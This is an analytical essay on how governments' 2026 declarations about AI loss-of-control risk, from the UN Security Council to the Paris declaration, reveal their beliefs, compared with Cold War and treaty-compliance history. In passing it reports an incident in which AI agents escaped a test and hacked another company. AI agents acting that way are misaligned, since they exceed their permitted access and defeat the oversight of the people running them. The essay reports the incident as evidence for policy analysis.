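The Council invited company heads to speak first. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent". Governments then responded in separate speeches, which are better evidence of what each one believes about AI risk than a common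 text, because no delegation could soften another's wording.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, went furthest. He told the Council that the executives "are right" to say the world cannot leave it to them to prevent disaster. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the state of AI to the dawn of the atomic age and to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Nineteen months earlier, the organiser of France's AI summit had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

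The American position hardly moved. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the US "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later, after agents built by an American company had hacked another company, he said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance. He was objecting to a remedy, though, and didn't deny the danger. Two days after his speech, the White House announced the incident channel with China, which gives no power to an international body. American wording changed after the incidents only in this setting, where the US gave up no authority.

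China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against countries forming a "clique" in technology and making others take sides. Xinhua reported that he asked for equal weight on development and security, and that Russia's delegate said reducing the risks of AI meant above all ensuring human control over it, with each state deciding how. Russia took this position despite having voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. Almost any government will now use the phrase "human control". A government reveals more when it says that people have already failed to keep control somewhere, as the leaders behind the Call did.

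### Paris in November

On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The next day, the Dutch government published a list of signatories with nine governments and nine companies. The companies include OpenAI and Hugging Face, which were on opposite sides of the July hack. The other seven are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Synthesia.

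The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on two kinds of danger. One is misuse, including in cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". No earlier declaration in this series had used the phrase "loss of control". The signatories also wrote about sharing information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents", so they treated failures of control as events that officials will need to report.

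Governments and companies jointly promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The companies separately promised to disclose what their models can do and where they fail, and to build fail-safe mechanisms for shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". The quoted words matter because the July agents escaped from a test, so a rule that applied only to released products would not have covered them. The companies also acknowledged the danger of people removing the safeguards from openly released models.

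The governments' own firmest promise was to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. They only "recognize the need" to clarify the law on liability for large-scale damage, partly to give AI companies legal certainty. Brakel had warned governments in September against building "a liability shield" for the companies, and this clause could lead to clearer liability or to less of it. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French safety group, said it lacks teeth.

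The demands had weakened since September, even as the signatories named the danger more plainly. The Call's leaders wanted mandatory testing before release, while the developers in Paris agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The leaders had also asked UN members to explore an institution that could verify compliance, but the Paris signatories would explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Much of the softening is probably because companies signed the Paris text and had not signed the Call.

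Negotiators may have disputed at least one word until late. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want urgent results on "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The version that the Élysée posted about an hour later adds "verification", although the signatories did not promise to verify anything. Ottawa may simply have published an older draft, but if negotiators did add the word at the end, someone thought it mattered.

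France's change is the most informative because Macron was president and host both times, and France had the same motive to play the danger down. It still had an AI industry to promote and investors to reassure. The text Macron sponsored in February 2025 barely mentioned risk. In November 2026 he wrote that people had already seen AI bring "real risks" to collective security, and the text he sponsored then named loss of control.

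### The two lists compared

| | Countries |
|---|---|
| On both lists | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Among the Call's first 20 but not on the Paris list | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| On the Paris list but not among the Call's first 20 | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
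| On neither | United States, China, India and most other countries |

Only five countries are on both lists. The other 15 governments didn't necessarily have second thoughts, because Macron's meeting had about 50 people and the list stayed open afterwards. The four newcomers evidently had no strong objection to the Call, since the text they endorsed credits it with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation.

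France and Britain had their own plans in September. France was about to chair the Security Council meeting and would host the Paris talks seven weeks later. Stanciuc noted that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in the week of the Call that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency. Governments with an initiative to launch may be reluctant to join someone else's. Given what Miliband said two days later, Britain's absence from the Call can't plausibly reflect a lack of concern.

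Trump came closest to giving an American reason. Speaking at the UN the day after the Call appeared, he rejected "globalist" control of AI and said the US would go on racing for undisputed leadership (Datoc (2026), *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). This explains why he would not support an international institution with powers of verification. It explains the American absence from the Paris list less well, because that text leaves standards to national authorities, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed it. The US did not sign even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion in Paris. Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" may be a better explanation, since a signature might have helped Americans who want new rules at home. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold (2026)) contrasted that wish even with Xi Jinping's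 position.

China's reasons are harder to identify. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that Beijing was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, and the Call's third demand was addressed to UN members. Fu Cong's complaint about cliques was aimed at major powers that seek "digital hegemony", which suggests he meant Washington. It may not explain why China refused a text drafted by two Nordic governments. Beijing may have objected to mandatory testing, or it may never have seriously considered signing a text it had not helped to write.

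### Demands that other countries would have to meet

None of the first 20 countries to sign the Call is home to a company that makes the most capable general-purpose models. Companies in the US and China would bear most of the cost of mandatory testing, while the signatories' voters would share in the benefit. The Call is therefore a weak signal under the theory of costly signals.

One of the governments behind it, Norway's, more or less admitted how little it could do. When the broadcaster NRK asked the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he conceded that the question was fair. He said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic means it had, because the research frontier lay with a few companies in a few countries (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). A small country's government would say this if it were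 frightened, but it might also say it to look responsible.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the companies' location matters. The starting estimate is again a 30% chance that a government fears loss of control. If, in countries without a leading developer, fearful governments sign 60% of the time and the others 45%, since signing has almost no consequences for them, a signature raises the estimate to about 36%. If, in countries where a leading developer would have to obey the rules, fearful governments sign 30% of the time and the others 5%, a signature raises it to 72%. No government of this second kind signed the Call. Britain is the nearest case on the Paris list, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the text it signed no longer contained the word "mandatory".

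Signing did have one drawback for countries without leading developers. Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI a year before, so the 20 governments knew that Washington would dislike a proposal for a new institution. Several of them depend on the US for their defence and for most of the AI they use. An indifferent government would have had some reason not to sign, so the signatures are a little more informative than they seem given that the leading developers are elsewhere.

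### Other reasons for stronger words

Even when a government used stronger words than it had before, fear may not be the reason. Each rival explanation makes a prediction that observers can check against the record.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The incidents made governments more afraid | The same leaders accept stronger wording and refer to the incidents | Five countries with unchanged leaders did so, and so did Macron |
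| Voters were worried | Mainly governments that could lose an election sign | Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the Emirates signed too |
| Company heads raised the alarm | Governments cite them and adopt their proposals | They did both |
| Hosts put their own interests into the text | The same host produces the same kind of text | France produced two very different ones |
| Fewer governments had to agree | Smaller groups write sharper texts | True in 2026, but not of the Seoul leaders |

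Public worry probably made it easier for elected leaders to sign, since a warning about AI would please anxious voters. It can't be the whole explanation, because the rulers of Bahrain and the Emirates face little electoral pressure. And if Americans are as anxious as Europeans, it doesn't explain why the United States refused to sign.

Warnings from AI companies are a more serious rival explanation. Amodei and Altman had both called for slower development before they spoke at the UN, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). The Call cites executives directly. At the Security Council, Amodei asked for common standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, and the Paris framework centers on the same two dangers. Companies may have commercial reasons for wanting such standards, because small competitors would find them harder to meet.

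However, executives had been warning governments for years. Altman and Amodei both signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction in May 2023, yet the governments that met in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 left the subject out of their texts. By September 2026 the executives were asking for a slowdown, which could hurt their own businesses, and they could point to an incident. The incidents probably made the warnings persuasive. If ministers believed the executives because of the Hugging Face incident, the warnings were how the evidence reached governments, and the stronger wording still reflects a change in belief.

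The hosts certainly shaped both texts. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, lists Macron and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, among the leaders who pressed for stronger controls that week, and each then had a text he could help write. But a host's agenda can change with the evidence, and France's appears to have done so. The small size of the Paris group probably also helped, but it can't be enough by itself, because the few governments behind the Seoul Declaration agreed on one of the mildest texts.

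For some governments, the incidents may have changed what they were willing to sign more than what they believed. Britain is the clearest example, because its ministers and its own testing institute were warning about loss of control before the agents escaped. Before the incidents, other governments may not have accepted a sentence about that risk, or signing one may have looked alarmist. The incidents seem to have changed minds more in France, though Macron's advisers may already have been divided in 2025.

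Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would make control of AI central to the G20 in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. The US, China and India all belong to the G20, so Britain cannot leave out the governments that were missing in the autumn of 2026. If the final G20 text mentions loss of control, governments with leading AI companies will have agreed to include it.

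## What did earlier declarations of shared danger turn out to reveal?

Outsiders will probably wait decades to read the cabinet papers behind the AI declarations and statements of 2023 to 2026. Some older statements about a shared danger can already be checked against other evidence, because archives have opened, insiders have defected or written memoirs, and governments have since acted in ways that matched or contradicted their words.

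### Malenkov and the end of civilisation

On 12 March 1954 Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, said in an election speech that war between the United States and the Soviet Union, "considering the modern means of warfare, would mean the end of world civilization". This contradicted Communist doctrine, which held that another world war would destroy capitalism and leave socialism victorious. In the Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994), Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok call the statement completely extraordinary. In the West, TIME's *The Cold War* reported that Russia's rulers had "begun at last" to tell their people the facts of the thermonuclear age.

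Malenkov's view matched that of his government's own experts. Around the same time, four senior physicists from the Soviet bomb project, including its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, wrote a paper on the danger of atomic war. An American hydrogen bomb tested on 1 March had just exploded with three times the predicted force and spread fallout over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. The physicists warned that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life impossible everywhere, and that mankind faced "an enormous threat of the termination of all life on Earth". They almost certainly overestimated the effect, but they had no obvious reason to frighten their own leaders with a number they didn't believe.

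The paper doesn't simply record what the physicists privately believed, though, because they drafted it as an article attacking an American plan to share nuclear material for peaceful use. The minister who sent it to Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, on 1 April suggested publishing it under other scientists' names. The physicists also mention tests from late March, so Malenkov can't have read the finished text before he spoke. Smirnov and Zubok think Kurchatov or the minister had probably told him the gist, which is plausible but a guess. Malenkov could also have drawn his own conclusion from the news, which broke the day before his speech, that the American test had forced people to evacuate.

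Khrushchev, the foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov, or both vetoed the article. After the two men criticised Malenkov at a party meeting in April, he retracted his statement and told the public that an atomic attack by the West would lead to the collapse of capitalism. In January 1955 the party's Central Committee voted to remove him as premier. Its decree, which Khrushchev read out at a meeting recorded in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955), called the sentence about civilisation "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". The decree also listed his alliance with the executed police chief Lavrenti Beria, his record on agriculture and his preference for consumer goods over heavy industry, so the sentence was only one of the charges his rivals used against him. He could have avoided that charge by repeating the usual line, as his colleague Anastas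 Mikoyan did on the same day in March.

The arguments against Malenkov were mainly about doctrine and morale, and neither Khrushchev nor Molotov based his case on what the bombs would do. Khrushchev said that talk of the end of civilisation would "demobilize people" and help the enemy. In the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), Molotov complained that the leader of the Italian Communists had repeated the same "gibberish".

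Someone who read these closed-door transcripts in 1955 might have concluded that Khrushchev didn't fear nuclear war. Six months later, at a summit in Geneva, his defence minister privately agreed with President Eisenhower that such a war would be senseless. Smirnov and Zubok infer that the minister spoke with Khrushchev's approval. Holloway reports in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that by April 1956 Khrushchev was telling an American official that nearly everyone knew war was unacceptable. Khrushchev may have changed his mind, or used a doctrine he doubted to bring down a rival. A leader's denial of danger is therefore weak evidence of what he believes when admitting the danger would harm his interests, even if he makes the denial in secret.

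Leaders can share a fear without declaring it. Those who met in Geneva published no major agreement, but Holloway argues that by the mid-1950s it had become common knowledge among them that nuclear war was unacceptable, meaning that each leader knew it, knew that the others knew it, and knew that the others knew that he knew. They learned this mostly by talking in private. Eisenhower, for instance, explained to the Soviet delegation over dinner how fallout would spread.

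Shared fear did not reliably produce restraint. Khrushchev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in 1958, possibly in part because of his physicists' warnings. But in October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever tested, and a year later Khrushchev brought the world close to nuclear war over Cuba.

### A treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention went further than any AI declaration, because its signatories accepted a legal duty not to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed it on 10 April 1972, although its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the US House of Representatives. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities and a large testing site. It could have begun producing thousands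 of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

Signing the Biological Weapons Convention didn't show which governments intended to comply, because the treaty had no on-site verification. Britain's draft had included it, but the American and Soviet negotiators took it out. A government that planned to keep its weapons could therefore sign as easily as one that planned to destroy them. The omission didn't identify the Soviet Union as the cheat either, because the United States had also agreed to it, despite having ended its own offensive programme. American conduct was much better evidence than the American signature. The United States announced the end of its programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

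American agencies had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence through a double agent, and after 1969 this included the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its germ programme. Soviet leaders who believed it might have thought that both sides were cheating, which could have given them an excuse. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had no effect on the Soviet decision.

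In October 1989 the director of a Soviet laboratory fled to Britain and revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. The following year the American and British governments asked Moscow to end it. Kanatjan Alibekov, an official of the programme, brought a written denial to the Soviet foreign ministry. According to slides from the University of Maryland (2013), the deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." The ministry went ahead with the reply anyway. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, but Russia later again denied that it had ever existed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

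The Soviet leaders lied when they promised to give up germ weapons, but they were probably sincere in calling them dangerous, since they maintained dozens of secret germ weapons facilities. A government that warns about frontier AI while continuing to build it can also be sincere about the danger.

### "A nuclear war cannot be won"

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. In their joint statement, they agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The sentence did not commit either country to giving up any warheads, and both were still building new ones.

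The evidence that Reagan meant it is strong. He had used the same words in a radio address to Americans in April 1982, when he had no Soviet leader to please. In October 1983 he wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed". In his memoirs he recalled that some people at the Pentagon still claimed a nuclear war was winnable, and that he thought they were crazy. He had reason to present himself well in a memoir written after a famous treaty, but the radio address and the diary entry predate the summit.

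Gorbachev's private record is more mixed. He said years later that he had refused to press the button for a simulated retaliation during a drill. But notes from his discussions with colleagues before the 1986 Reykjavik summit show he also worried that the Soviet Union would lose the next round of the arms race because it had reached the limit of what it could afford. A leader who feared only bankruptcy would also have wanted to sign. Gorbachev probably feared both bankruptcy and nuclear war.

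The two leaders' later actions are better evidence than either man's recollections. In December 1987 they signed a treaty abolishing a class of ground-launched missiles. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors watch. An insincere government has reason to refuse such a demanding commitment, and the Soviet Union had resisted on-site inspection for decades.

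Yet Gorbachev was no more honest than his predecessors about germ weapons. Politburo papers show that he knew about the illegal programme, and Leitenberg reports that he repeatedly denied it to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher. American and British officials raised the subject as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, while his government was still destroying missiles in front of American inspectors. He was politically weak by then and his own military lied to him, which may explain why he didn't end the programme. Anyone who trusted him on germ weapons because he had been honest about missiles would have been wrong, so a government's record on one danger is a poor substitute for evidence on another.

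On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days after that he raised the alert level of Russia's nuclear forces.

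Putin may still have believed the sentence. A nuclear threat frightens people because they think nuclear war would be a disaster, and a leader can share that view and exploit it, as Khrushchev had done. But the text revealed little about what Russia would do next. The sentence had been informative in 1985 because Reagan was known for his hostility to the Soviet Union and because inspections followed. By 2022 it was a stock phrase that no nuclear power could easily refuse to repeat.

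### Do governments that sign behave differently?

These cases are famous partly because something dramatic came out afterwards, so they can't show how often governments mean what they sign. Political scientists have studied that question across many treaties and countries.

The evidence on human rights treaties is discouraging. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years in areas such as torture and fair trials. Countries that had ratified a treaty often had better records than those that hadn't. But once she allowed for other differences between countries, ratification was quite often associated with worse conduct than expected. Her explanation was that governments get credit for joining a treaty even when monitoring is weak, which relieves the pressure on them to change.

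Washington Monthly called this pattern one of the "weirder findings" in political science and reported a different explanation by Yonatan Lupu. Some kinds of state are more likely to join treaties, so simply comparing members with non-members confuses a treaty's effects with the character of the states that join. Lupu estimated governments' preferences with a method that scholars use to place members of the US Congress on a scale, then compared states that joined with similar states that didn't. Poliscidata's *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, a summary of his article, reports that the convention on women's rights improved conduct but that the torture convention and the covenant on civil and political rights had no notable effect.

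Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules promise not to restrict ordinary payments abroad, such as those for imports. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that countries that had accepted it were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before signing. In those last four years they already behaved like signatories. She compares this to a drug trial in which patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug. If those who took it were different to begin with, their later health says little about the drug. In her view, countries mostly signed because they had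 already opened up, and the treaty had "little constraining power" of its own.

Her method had to account for factors that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policies. She used one equation for the decision to sign and two for conduct, one for signatories and one for the rest, and let the unexplained parts of the equations be related. She found that the unmeasured factors that made a country more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments.

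Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argued that von Stein's estimates were statistically unreliable and that most of the gap between her result and the original one came from other choices, such as how to allow for the time since a country's last restriction. They also used a different design, in which they tried to match each country that signed with one that hadn't but had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. They found matches for 42 to 47 of their 66 signatories.

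| Study | How it allows for differences between countries | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Adjusts for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein | Also models unmeasured differences | About 13 points soon after a country's last restriction, and close to zero later |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matches each signatory with a similar non-signatory | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 in the year after |

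Their estimate for the year after signing has a plausible range of 4 to 43 points, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. They also concede that matching can't correct for unmeasured differences. Simmons later called the methods for separating the two effects, including her own, "highly imperfect".

### Which result would make a signature good evidence?

An agreement screens if the governments that sign it would have complied anyway, and it constrains if signing changes what they do. People who hope international law can improve the world want to find that agreements constrain, but an observer can learn more about what a government already believes if they screen.

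A treaty can change what governments do without its signatures revealing what they believed beforehand. Suppose a lottery decided which countries signed, and the signatories then behaved better because they feared the embarrassment of breaking their word. Researchers could measure the treaty's effect because signing was random, but for the same reason a signature would reveal nothing about a government's earlier beliefs. If instead only governments that already intended to comply were willing to sign, each signature would be excellent evidence of what they believed, even though the treaty changed nothing.

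Simmons and Hopkins point out that a treaty can both screen out governments that don't mean to comply and constrain those that do. Ratifying one is difficult because a government has to assemble supporters who want the policy and also want to make it hard to reverse, so insincere governments usually stay out. Later, when a crisis tempts a sincere government to break the rules, the risk to its reputation gives it a reason not to. This seems more sensible than choosing one explanation or the other. On this view, a government that opens up shortly before signing may be doing so because it plans to sign, which would also be an effect of the treaty.

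The IMF data allow a rough calculation of how much a signature reveals. In von Stein's sample, countries restricted payments in 26% of the years after they signed and in 76% of the years in which they hadn't signed. Payments were free in 46% of all the years, so learning only that a country had signed would raise an observer's estimate that its payments were free from 46% to 74%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, compared with 1.1 for the mild summit text in the invented example and 4 for the clause admitting inspectors. The ratio is a high estimate of what signing reveals, because it combines screening with any effect of the treaty itself.

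The signature was so informative partly because IMF staff met member governments every year, urged them to remove restrictions, and usually encouraged them to sign only once they had done so. Most human rights treaties have no such filter, and neither did the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet leadership also avoided the obstacle that Simmons and Hopkins rely on, because it didn't need to persuade a parliament that could refuse.

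### Where the AI texts differ

Governments that endorse an AI declaration don't have to ratify it, and summit hosts don't check whether they have acted on the issue beforehand. Evidence from treaties suggests that these declarations do less to separate committed governments from uncommitted ones than Article VIII does, and probably less than human rights treaties do. The lack of ratification matters most for democracies, because that is when a democratic government has to win over people who could refuse.

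AI declarations are also harder to check against what governments do. Observers could tell whether a country restricted payments in a given year, and inspectors could count missiles, but outsiders can check few of the promises in the AI texts that way.

The danger of nuclear weapons was easier to establish in 1954 than the danger of AI is now. Physicists could measure the force of an explosion, and leaders on both sides could read the results, even if estimates of the wider effects varied. A mild statement from someone who had read Kurchatov's paper would therefore have been evasive. Experts are still divided about loss of control of AI, so a mild declaration today may accurately reflect what a cabinet thinks.

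Historians waited about forty years to learn that Malenkov's alarm matched that of his own physicists, who worked in secret for the state. Anyone can now compare a government's text on AI with expert opinion on the day it appears, because many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for companies or universities and say publicly what worries them. Company executives have interests of their own, as the Soviet physicists did.

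An American or Chinese leader would come closest to Malenkov by telling a domestic audience that the AI race itself could end in disaster even for the winner. By contrast, the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear launches contradicted neither country's policy. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that neither side could win a nuclear war, but none of the main AI texts says that nobody can win the race to build the most powerful systems. Trump has promised Americans that they will win it.
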